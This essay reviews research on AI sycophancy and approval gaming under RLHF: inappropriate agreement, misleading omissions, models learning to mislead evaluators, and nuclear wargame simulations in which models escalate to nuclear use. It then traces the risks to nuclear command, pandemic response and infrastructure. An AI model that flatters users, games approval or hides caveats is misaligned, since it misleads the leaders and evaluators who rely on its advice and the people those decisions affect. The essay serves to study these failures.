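Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta sorted the choices in three datasets by how much harm mistaken agreement could do. In Chatbot Arena, where website visitors vote between answers from two models, the margin in favour of the more agreeable answer rose from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes. In HH-RLHF, where paid workers judged which answer was more helpful, the margin fell from 12.5 to 2.9. In Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries, it stayed close to zero.

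So raters were more cautious about serious matters in one dataset, less cautious in another, and about equally cautious in the third. Even in HH-RLHF, caution narrowed the margin but didn't reverse it. These figures cover true beliefs as well as false ones, so they don't show exactly how raters treat a dangerous mistake. Still, given these results, we can't safely assume that raters will supply the missing concern for harm.

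A model can also learn to agree with false claims from being rewarded for agreeing with true ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of true claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement earns reward. A reward model that has learned this pattern could favour the forager's mistake even if no rater ever approved a dangerous answer.

The most direct test of this kind of transfer used a language model as the judge instead of human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on about 31,000 prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations. The judge scored its answers for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and some of the scoring guides rewarded the model for avoiding a correction even when the user had the facts wrong. The models were then tested on separate messages, all with medium or high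 stakes. Models trained to value these qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained to value their opposites. The difference grew steadily during training and appeared for all 20 values.

The pressure therefore carried over to new and more consequential messages, although the effect was small. The researchers picked the 20 values because a judge was likely to confuse them with agreement, and 20 values picked at random moved the results in both directions. The training prompts also covered various subjects, so the experiment did not cleanly test training on trivial matters alone.

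Tests of finished models give little sign that they become more careful as the stakes rise. *FIGS* (2026) tested models on 500 conversations in which a user applies pressure, each labelled as low, medium or high severity. Averaged over eight models, the labels barely predicted how often a model gave in. The subject mattered far more, with a failure rate of 57% on family and friends and 30% on science and technology. *FIGS* suggests that pressure may work best where the model has few checkable facts to rely on. Models could therefore give in more often on a grave decision based on unclear reports than on a physics question.

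Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 14 models. They measured how much more often the models agreed inappropriately when a short profile of the user preceded the question. The increase was 6.99 percentage points at high stakes and 6.94 at medium stakes. The user's apparent openness to disagreement did make a large difference. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of users who seemed to have made up their minds and 14.0% of those who invited criticism. This is worrying because the people who most need correction are often already sure.

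In both tests, "high stakes" meant an invented conversation where a mistake could damage somebody's health, savings or relationships. No model had information that a real disaster was about to happen or had been specially trained for an emergency role. The results count against the idea that models automatically become more truthful when a subject is serious, but they do not establish how often a system would give gamed advice in a real critical case.

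That rate could vary widely between models. In the tests without a profile, inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% in the best of the 14 models to 47.88% in the worst. Substituting these rates for the invented 0.1 in the earlier calculation, with everything else unchanged, gives a chance of catastrophe over 20 critical cases of about 0.07% with the best model and 17.5% with the worst. Neither figure is a forecast, because the researchers wrote their questions to provoke agreement, but the choice of model could matter as much as any later safeguard.

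A sycophantic adviser may still improve decisions on average. Conlon and Schwardmann gave people a language model's advice on 30 kinds of decision. The advice tended to move people away from their initial leanings, contrary to what most experts they surveyed had predicted. The model flattered users and gave more considerations favoring their side, but the information it provided usually outweighed this. When they made the model more sycophantic, the benefit shrank. An average benefit is a good reason to use such advice for ordinary choices, but we can infer less from it about critical cases.

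### Answers that please without a false statement

Even if the forager's chatbot never says that the mushrooms are safe, it could fail by giving a good, accurate recipe for paddy straw mushrooms and leaving out that death caps look like them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count such omission as a form of sycophancy, alongside open agreement, backing down under pressure, and deferring to the user's judgement when the model should have given its own. They also list certainty matching, where the model sounds as sure or as doubtful as the user does, whatever the evidence supports.

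Hedging can serve the same purpose. In one of their examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism. The sycophantic answer calls the science complex and still debated, although the evidence strongly rejects any link, and invites the user to go on. Because the answer never says that vaccines cause autism, a reviewer who looked only for false claims of fact might find little to object to beyond the tone.

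Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, therefore define sycophancy without requiring a factual error. They count an answer as sycophantic if it becomes less sound by moving towards a cue from the user, such as a belief or a hope. Warmth alone does not qualify, but building on a false premise or giving misleading praise can. They also propose grading each case by the harm it could do, which most tests leave out. So far they have tried the scheme on only 48 examples.

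*Pander Score* (2026) measures how far a model's support for a factual claim follows the user's apparent opinion when the user has supplied no new evidence. Many tests record only whether a model changes its answer, so they miss cases where it keeps the same answer but expresses it with less conviction when the user disagrees. For the forager, a change from "probably poisonous" to "possibly poisonous" could decide whether they eat the mushrooms.

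These differences make published rates hard to compare. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five common ways of measuring sycophancy and found that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic. A model may change its answer after "Are you sure?" because training has produced something like a desire to please, or because the model is unstable and would have changed its answer anyway. Either can harm the user, but only the first would be evidence that selection for approval caused the change.

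### The experiment on misleading evaluators, and what followed

For some time, the best-known evidence that ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing came from Wen and colleagues. In their programming task, the trained model's faulty code passed the evaluators' simple tests, which shows how this could happen. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its code passed the two simplest tests available, as a stand-in for human approval. Evaluators misjudged 45.7% of the programs after training, up from 31.3% before.

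Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the other task, in which a model answered questions about long stories. The training code had cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the right answer in 86–88% of cases. The reward model was never given the stories, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check whether it was true. When they reran the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

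Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full stories, switching to a newer language model that could fit them. Accuracy now rose during training, from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward went up. The original study's first author told them that judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either. They replied that those judges had other aids, and that the published paper did not mention the missing text.

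The criticism greatly weakens the story task as evidence about ordinary RLHF. It also weakens the earlier estimate of how much more persuasive gamed advice might be. The critics did not rerun the version of the task that produced the figures for that estimate, but its reward model had the same blind spot. The programming task has a milder fault: the code truncated about a third of the prompts.

Some of the original concern remains. Chandna and colleagues repaired only one version of the story task and did not repeat the part with human evaluators, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's remaining mistakes were more convincing. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products, including a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Their result suggests that training for approval favours the truth when the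 model can find it and the reward depends on it. In a crisis, leaders and their advisers often lack the facts that would settle a question. The faulty experiment may resemble that situation more closely than the repaired one, although neither group of researchers designed its experiment for that purpose.

### Subordinates who report what the boss believes

Economists described a similar pressure among people long before RLHF. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that workers have a reason to conform to a supervisor's opinion when they are assessed by the supervisor's own judgement. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the model with a boss who wants to know a number, such as how many weeks a project will take. The boss has a rough estimate, and an employee can work hard to produce a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can reward effort only by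 paying the employee more when the two estimates are close.

This works while the employee does not know what the boss thinks. The boss's estimate is a rough measure of the truth, so the employee can best match it by estimating the truth well. But suppose the employee's evidence points to ten weeks and the employee learns that the boss expects six. An honest report would now miss the boss's estimate by four weeks, so a rational employee reports six. The boss then becomes more confident in six weeks without having gained any evidence for it.

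The pay in this model depends on the distance between two opinions. Like the formula for RLHF, it has no term for what happens if both opinions are wrong. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay, and accept less effort, to keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, disagree that firms face this choice, showing that a well-designed contract can make the worker both try hard and tell the truth. Their result concerns workers who understand the contract and respond to it, so it gives developers some hope of designing better rewards but no ready method.

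Employees in these models work out what will please the boss, but a language model can be sycophantic without doing so. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) describes human sycophancy as deliberate and AI sycophancy as a statistical tendency that applies across all topics and users. An employee who flatters the boss about a schedule may still speak up about a fire, because the employee understands the danger and may be in the building too. A language model will make the same exception for grave decisions only if it learned to in training.

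Prendergast's model also suggests a partial remedy, hiding the boss's opinion. Overcoming Bias objects that real bosses tend to make their views clear, perhaps because their own superiors judge them by whether their staff agree. People who consult chatbots often reveal their views too. The forager could ask what the mushrooms are without naming a species, so that the model has no stated belief to agree with. This would not help if the raters had made the same mistake as the forager, because they would have approved the wrong answer.

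Users also find it harder to hide their opinions from a chatbot that already has information about them. In the experiments by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, placing a profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 0.3 to 21.4 percentage points. A profile of somebody else had little effect. An assistant that keeps a record of its user's opinions may therefore favour those opinions even when the user asks a neutral question.

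## Nuclear command support

The decision to launch nuclear weapons is the clearest case in which a single error is catastrophic. A mistaken launch could kill millions of people, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile. Hardly anyone proposes letting a language model make this decision, but a model might write the summary a leader reads just before making it. If training for approval had made that summary wrong, the leader would have very little time to discover the error.

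### Where AI enters the decision

The United States controls its nuclear forces through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), a network of sensors, command posts, procedures and communication links. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) lists the five functions that a 2022 Pentagon review assigned to NC3: detecting and identifying an attack, planning responses, connecting the president with advisers, carrying the president's orders, and managing the weapons.

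Software already does part of the detection. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes radars that track possible launches semi-automatically while human operators interpret the results. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and point out connections that analysts might miss.

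Plans for AI in nuclear planning and advice are less clear. General Anthony Cotton, who led the command in charge of US nuclear forces, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions. He also saw opportunities to bring AI into the nuclear systems themselves. Six months later, Shanahan, a retired US lieutenant general, found no evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems or its formal decision procedures. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless Shanahan was counting only firm plans. Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that the Pentagon was giving nuclear operations a lower priority than intelligence analysis, planning and office work.

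Shanahan worries more about generative AI influencing nuclear decisions indirectly. The US Air Force alone owns over 100 NC3 systems, and many ordinary military networks feed information into them. An analyst might ask a chatbot to draft an assessment of an enemy's troop movements, another office might copy the conclusion into a briefing, and nuclear planners might rely on that briefing. The leader who sees it would not know that a chatbot was involved. Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

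Commercial models already do military work close to nuclear command support. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* reports that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude during the January 2026 raid on Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. xAI also signed an agreement that lets the military use its model Grok in classified systems. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, Claude is reportedly part of Palantir's Maven Smart System. They describe tools that analyse intelligence, recommend targets and rank courses of action for commanders, and say the Pentagon has used such tools in Iran. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons does not cover these tools because they advise people rather than fire weapons.

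Agahi connects this kind of use with a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab on February 28, 2026, which killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi cites the strike as a warning against relying on AI assessments without properly checking the underlying intelligence. That is a different fault from approval gaming, and none of these accounts describes a model that flattered a commander. But they do show that armed forces now use general-purpose models, of the kind developers train on human ratings, to help prepare decisions about lethal force.

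### Minutes to decide, and promises of human control

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and less if a submarine fires it from near the coast. Detection, assessment and briefing use up part of that time. Shanahan notes that leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate in some crises. But if a state plans to launch its missiles on warning, before the enemy's missiles land, its leader may have only minutes to decide.

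According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea. The best-known statement is the non-binding agreement that presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached in November 2024.

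In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. This wording matters for gamed advice because it covers more than the launch itself, although their paper does not mention AI. Shanahan points out that the State Department put similar language in a draft declaration on military AI but left it out of the final version. Cotton repeated the broader promise in 2025. Congress has also adopted a policy statement that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's order.

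All of these promises guard against a machine that launches missiles by itself. They guard much less against a misleading summary, because a president who has read one is still a human making the decision. Even the promise about "informing" might allow an analyst to read a chatbot's assessment, find it persuasive and pass it on. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* similarly argues that it is unclear what meaningful human control means when leaders depend on AI assessments, or have so little time that they must.

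### How approval could distort the advice

During a tense week, a satellite might report two missile launches, and a commander might tell an AI assistant that this looks like the start of an attack. The satellite has a history of faults, and no radar has seen a missile. An answer gamed for the commander's approval could mislead without inventing anything. It might give four good reasons to believe the warning and leave out the satellite's history. It might change "no radar has confirmed this" to "radar confirmation is pending", or express high confidence when the evidence justifies very little.

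An adviser's agreement is informative only if the adviser would probably have disagreed had the facts been different. Suppose a commander starts with a 10% belief that an attack is real. An honest but imperfect assistant would agree that it is real 90% of the time in a true attack and 10% of the time in a false alarm. Its agreement multiplies the odds by 9, from 1:9 to 1:1, so the commander's belief should rise to 50%. If training for approval raises the two rates of agreement to 98% and 70%, agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.4, and the commander's belief should rise to just 13%, but a commander who doesn't know about the change will still go to 50%.

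Prendergast's boss made the same mistake by becoming surer of a six-week estimate because an employee repeated it. *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (Yarhi-Milo, 2026) applies the worry to heads of state, who may get their own assumptions back from AI as objective analysis.

*Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025) treats sycophancy in military AI most directly. Kwik expects sycophancy to worsen commanders' existing biases in the short term and to make whole organisations trust the system too much in the long term. Developers can reduce the problem with further training, but Kwik doubts that they can ever remove it at the design stage. Armed forces would therefore also have to train users to expect it and set up procedures that limit the damage. Kwik's argument is theoretical and is offered as a starting point for more detailed research. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also list sycophancy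 among the ways these tools could fail. Their example is a system that underestimates civilian deaths when an accurate estimate would get in the way of the mission. Researchers have seen such failures in experiments with advanced models, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways report no case from the field.

An agreeable AI assistant could reinforce leaders' existing biases. McDermott (2026) discusses several that affect nuclear decisions, including overconfidence and the illusion of validity, which is the tendency to trust a judgement because the evidence seems to fit together well. Slovic and Lin (2020) argued that fast, intuitive reactions dominate human thinking and may be the worst way to decide about nuclear weapons. In October 2026, they extended the argument to AI in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026), warning that current systems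 could amplify leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information. Sycophancy would worsen the first of these problems by making a hasty intuition look like careful analysis, but the other two could occur even with a perfectly honest system.

A military might train its assistant further on ratings its own officers give during exercises. If nearly every exercise simulates a real attack, officers will tend to give low ratings to an assistant that keeps suggesting that a sensor is faulty. The assistant would learn to confirm warnings, and it would appear to perform very well until the first false alarm. Planners could avoid this by including many false alarms in the exercises and rewarding well-founded doubt. But they would still be working with peacetime data, and Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between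 peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to making AI safe for nuclear decisions.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning computers. Fighter planes and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers then checked directly with the satellites and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert within minutes.

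Evidence that had not passed through the faulty computers stopped this alarm. An AI assistant that read only those computers would have repeated their error. With access to the raw sensor data, a good assistant could have pointed out at once that the data did not match the alarm, perhaps sooner than the officers did. An assistant that had learned to game approval might have given the same data less weight, depending on what the user asked. An officer who asks "How many missiles are coming?" has already assumed an attack, and the assistant is most likely to please that officer by giving a number.

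The second alarm came on September 26, 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. The Soviet satellite warning system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. He also knew that ground radar had detected nothing, although it was too early for radar to confirm or rule out an attack. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently caused the false alarm.

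In the 1983 Soviet false alarm, the main protection was Stanislav Petrov's doubt about the satellite warning. An AI assistant that agreed with its user would have agreed with Petrov and been right by luck, but it would also have agreed with another officer who believed the warning. The report to superiors would still have depended on who was on duty that night, and either officer would have felt surer of it.

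The assistant could also have done harm further up the chain of command. Petrov had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for radar even if he had reported an attack. But suppose the assistant had summarised the night's events for them and had learned to leave out awkward qualifications. A summary reading "satellites detect five launches" would be accurate, but it would omit that five missiles were strangely few for a first strike, as well as the duty officer's reasons for distrusting the equipment.

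Ratings after the event might not have corrected this. Petrov later said that his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep the operations log up to date. A model trained on their approval would have received a mixed signal about his correct decision to report the warning as a false alarm.

### What the nuclear simulations measure

Several recent experiments put language models in charge of simulated nuclear crises. Most measure escalation, meaning how readily a model recommends threats or force. Escalation is different from sycophancy, because a model can recommend force without seeking approval, and a sycophantic model will sound peaceful when it advises a leader who wants peace.

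Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, built the largest of the experiments discussed here. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country was making the decision and added different sentences, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend either no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

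The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% to 23% of their escalation answers. ERNIE and GLM, both Chinese models, were at the two ends of this range. Almost all of these choices were threats, since every model recommended actual nuclear use less than 2% of the time. Averaged over the models, the nuclear share was 31% when North Korea was making the decision and 10% when the United States was. This gap may be bias, or it may reflect real differences in what the countries have said they would do.

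The models were also inconsistent. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This inconsistency could let approval affect the advice even if training had never favoured approval-seeking. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of its answers to a question. A staff officer who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one such answer (1 − 0.8⁵). If the officer knows the boss wants a threat, the officer can show that answer and delete the others.

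Jensen and colleagues also tested the effect of pressure by adding sentences to each plain scenario. These sentences stated that the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. They significantly increased the nuclear share for three of the eight models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM. When the sentences instead mentioned a tactical strike, which uses smaller battlefield weapons, only DeepSeek's share changed significantly, by 5.4 points.

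This is close to a test of sycophancy but falls short, because the sentences describe a more dangerous situation, which could be a legitimate reason to change the advice, and do not tell the model what the leader believes. The benchmark also has no correct answers, so a change of answer need not be an error. The prompts on arms control and on whether to acquire nuclear weapons do include a local official's opinion, but they always include one, so there is no version without it for comparison. Researchers could use these prompts to test sycophancy by reversing the official's opinion and keeping everything else the same.

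The results do not show which model would make the best adviser, and Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) cautions against reading them as a ranking.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and in 76% at least one threatened a strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

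GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Payne scored the options on a scale where tactical nuclear use begins at 450 and all-out nuclear war is 1,000. The median of GPT-5.2's highest score per game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios might explain part of the difference. Even so, tests without time pressure would have greatly understated how far this model would escalate.

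The design also pushed the games towards war. Payne included random accidents that replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent things like miscommunication. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that the accidents could only escalate a game, and only after it had reached the nuclear levels. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games and caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars. They therefore inflated the count of all-out wars, but their effect on the 95% figure is less clear.

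Payne suggests that RLHF may have given GPT-5.2 a habit of restraint, since raters tend to reward diplomatic language, and that this habit held until defeat seemed certain. Payne says that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. If it is true, training for approval made the model safer in calm conditions, which counts against the assumption that such training always makes models more dangerous. But the restraint might disappear in the conditions where it matters most. GPT-5.2 also described a plan for multiple nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited". A leader might find those words reassuring, although it is impossible to tell from the game whether training for approval influenced them.

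League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got quite different results from a similar game. Two nuclear states, Red and Blue, faced a crisis over a disputed border. When the models set their own aims, they avoided war, even after League and Dawson gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons. In a third version, Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suggest that a game's goals may cause escalation more than the model's character does. They ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, so they do not know which difference mattered.

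The wording of a leader's question could shape the advice even without sycophancy. A model might give more aggressive advice when asked "How do we win this?" than when asked "What should we do?" The model would be following instructions, but in a crisis the effect could resemble flattery, since the advice would depend on what the leader already wanted.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What it measures | Bearing on approval gaming |
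|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Country, pressure, repeated runs | Escalation and consistency | Indirect. They never reversed a user's opinion. |
| Payne | Opponent and scenario, including deadlines | Escalation between models | A conjecture that RLHF produced restraint |
| League and Dawson | Weapons and objectives | Escalation between models | None |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Profile of the user | Inappropriate agreement | Direct, but in everyday conversations |

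Most of the evidence that models defer to a user's opinion comes from everyday subjects, while research on models in nuclear settings mainly examines other questions. A direct test would give a model the same ambiguous warning several times, vary only the commander's stated belief, and record how much the model's estimate of the chance of an attack changes.

### Whether a leader would act on the advice

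Relying on a human to decide assumes that the human can resist a wrong answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers chose difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. With the advice available, people almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without it, but nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes helped, but people still declined far less often than without AI.

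Trained officers with a country's survival at stake would probably be more careful than people answering quiz questions. Still, the experiments concern the habit that ended the 1979 alarm, withholding judgement until someone had checked. Shanahan expects people to trust machines too much, especially when time is short, the evidence is ambiguous and stress is extreme.

Few formal obstacles would remain once a president had decided to launch. In the United States, the president alone has the authority to order a nuclear strike. Advisers may object, but the president does not need their consent, and they may have read the same summary. Hays describes a principle of "negative control", under which nobody can use the weapons without the president's explicit authorisation. It protects against a rogue officer or a stolen weapon, but not against a president who believes a false warning.

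Correcting the fault after the first error helps very little here because critical cases are so rare. If we use the invented figures from the earlier risk calculation but assume four critical cases instead of 20, the total risk is about 0.8%. If developers removed the fault completely after the first gamed answer, the risk would fall only to about 0.7%, whereas the same repair more than halved the risk over 20 cases.

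Defenders of correction can reply that developers can fix this kind of error before a nuclear crisis, because an assistant that flatters analysts about fuel supplies or troop movements makes it many times a week, with much less serious consequences. This is the best hope for correction in nuclear command, but it works only if someone later discovers that the analysts were wrong, which is often hard in intelligence work, and if the fix still holds when a frightened leader has six minutes left to decide.

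### How AI could make nuclear war less likely

People and older machines produced the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 without language models, so the fair comparison for AI is with a system that already fails. Agahi describes several ways AI could improve that system. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles and combine the result with data from other sensors, so that a single fault would be less likely to look like an attack. It could also monitor the sensors for unusual readings that suggest a malfunction. Such tools might well have recognized that sunlight on clouds caused the 1983 alarm.

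Shanahan also lists better tracking of other states' forces, better monitoring of arms-control agreements and safer warheads as possible benefits, but thinks the dangers of much faster decisions or less human involvement would probably outweigh them. Better tracking can also backfire, because a state that fears its submarines are no longer hidden has more reason to strike first. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the fear of AI launching weapons has led researchers and policymakers to neglect more realistic threats.

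An advisory model could also help by reminding a hurried leader of past false alarms or prompting them to consider other explanations for the warning. Conlon and Schwardmann found that AI advice tended to move people away from their initial leanings, even though the model flattered them. In tests by Jensen and colleagues, the models almost never recommended using a nuclear weapon. A leader inclined to launch might therefore get useful resistance, provided the model maintained it after the leader objected.

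Approval gaming threatens some of these benefits more than others. Developers can train a missile detector on recorded test launches and known false tracks, where they know the right answer and don't need to rely on anyone's opinion of the output. They have no such record of correct advice to a president in a nuclear crisis, so training a model to give that advice would have to rely much more on what people found convincing. Agahi notes that a detector alone can't determine whether a launch is a genuine threat, because that also takes political and military context.

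If better detection halves the number of false alarms that reach a leader, but a persuasive assistant doubles the chance that the leader acts on a gamed answer, the overall risk stays about the same. But a state can use the detector without the assistant, because software can classify infrared signals without any information about the president's views.

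## Pandemic response and control of critical infrastructure

Unlike a mistaken missile launch, errors in pandemic response and infrastructure control are correctable, since governments can change their policy during an epidemic and engineers can restart a failed power grid. But most of the harm may happen before a correction takes effect, because infections multiply while officials wait for evidence and a grid can collapse before its operators can react.

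### How delay multiplies infections

Early in an epidemic, the number of infections grows by a roughly constant factor each day. If it doubles every d days, a delay of t days in responding multiplies it by 2^(t/d). With a doubling time of 3.5 days, 1,000 infections become 4,000 after a one-week delay and 16,000 after a two-week delay.

The second week of delay therefore adds 12,000 infections, compared with 3,000 in the first. With the tax chatbot, taking twice as long to fix the fault would only have doubled the loss. In an epidemic, the harm from each further day of delay keeps rising until people change their behaviour or become immune, so a bound such as ρk, which uses the same maximum loss for every decision, is informative only if ρ is at least as large as the loss from the worst day.

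Officials also see the growth late. If infections double every 3.5 days and a positive test result arrives nine days after a person becomes contagious, the latest figures show an epidemic about a sixth of its current size (2^(9/3.5) ≈ 6), even if every infected person eventually gets a test.

England's first wave of COVID-19 followed this arithmetic closely. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) reports that confirmed cases grew by an estimated factor of about 1.21 a day before the first measures took effect, doubling every 3.6 days. The study then simulated the same measures one or two weeks earlier. In the simulation, starting one week earlier reduced total confirmed cases up to 1 June 2020 by 74% and prevented about 34,000 deaths, and starting two weeks earlier reduced cases by 93%. The growth factor alone gives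 the same percentages (1 − 1.21⁻⁷ and 1 − 1.21⁻¹⁴). The simulation is therefore weak evidence that growth was exponential, since the model assumes it, but it shows how much difference a week would have made if it was.

Under lockdown, cases fell by about 4% a day, so reversing one week of uncontrolled spread took about 33 days. In the simulation by Arnold and colleagues, acting a week earlier would have shortened the full lockdown by a similar amount, from 69 days to 35.

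Arnold and colleagues compare their result with a 2020 study of the United States by Pei, Kandula and Shaman, who used a more detailed model that simulated travel between 3,142 counties. Pei's team fitted the model to reported cases and deaths, using data on people's movements, to estimate how fast the virus was spreading in each area between 15 March and 3 May. They then shifted all these estimates a week earlier and reran the model. In that run, the country had 57% fewer reported infections and 54% (about 35,000) fewer deaths by 3 May. Shifting the estimates two weeks earlier reduced both by 89%.

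These figures assume that people would have complied just as well a week sooner, when fewer had seen anyone fall ill, and the researchers acknowledged that this might not hold. Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, a review of the study, adds that the model treats all the control measures as one, so it can't show which mattered, and that its results apply mainly to large cities.

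In another simulation, Pei and colleagues relaxed the measures in early May. Reported cases kept falling for almost two weeks before a large new wave appeared, and responding to it a week later led to about 32,000 additional deaths by July. An adviser who had called the reopening safe would have looked right for almost two weeks, long enough to receive many approving ratings.

Other studies differ on how much timing matters. A model of New York City in *Impact of Timing of and Adherence to Social Distancing Measures* suggests that acting a week earlier would have cut cases by 77% and acting a week later would have multiplied them by more than six. In its main analysis, *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that timing shifted the peak in cases and deaths by only about a day, although the effect was stronger in regions that acted late. But that study measured the date of the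 peak rather than the number of people infected, and an early order can make a peak much lower without moving it far.

### Why reassuring advice may win approval

Governments might delay because the people who judge them, or their advisers, do not reward early action. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, looked for this pattern in American voting after natural disasters. They compared federal spending in the country's 3,141 counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004, allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national swings. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, from preparedness, such as flood protection.

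When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Over the period they studied, the government's preparedness spending fell from 28 cents per dollar of relief to 5 cents.

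If relief wins votes and preparedness does not, elections will tend to keep governments that favour relief, even if no politician deceives anyone. RLHF similarly reinforces answers that raters like. Some politicians may also notice the pattern and follow it deliberately, but election results can't show whether they do.

Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons for the voters' behaviour. One is that the benefits of preparation may arrive years later, under another president. This doesn't seem to be the main reason, because voters ignored even projects that began and ended within a single term. Another is that nobody can observe how bad a flood would have been without the flood wall.

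Successful advice in an epidemic has the same problem. Suppose an adviser recommends closing schools and restaurants, the government agrees, and infections stay at 1,000 instead of growing to 16,000. People who rate the advice afterwards see a small outbreak and expensive closures, and may conclude that the adviser exaggerated. A model trained on their ratings would learn to recommend milder measures, even though the original advice was right.

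Natural disasters are an imperfect comparison for pandemics, which can double in size every few days while officials deliberate. Voters may also value preparation more than the election results imply. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises 2022 research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, which found more public interest in preparedness than earlier work had suggested. Legislators typically assume that the public prefers relief. If they are wrong, they are neglecting preparation to satisfy a preference that voters don't have, much like a reward model that predicts its raters' preferences badly.

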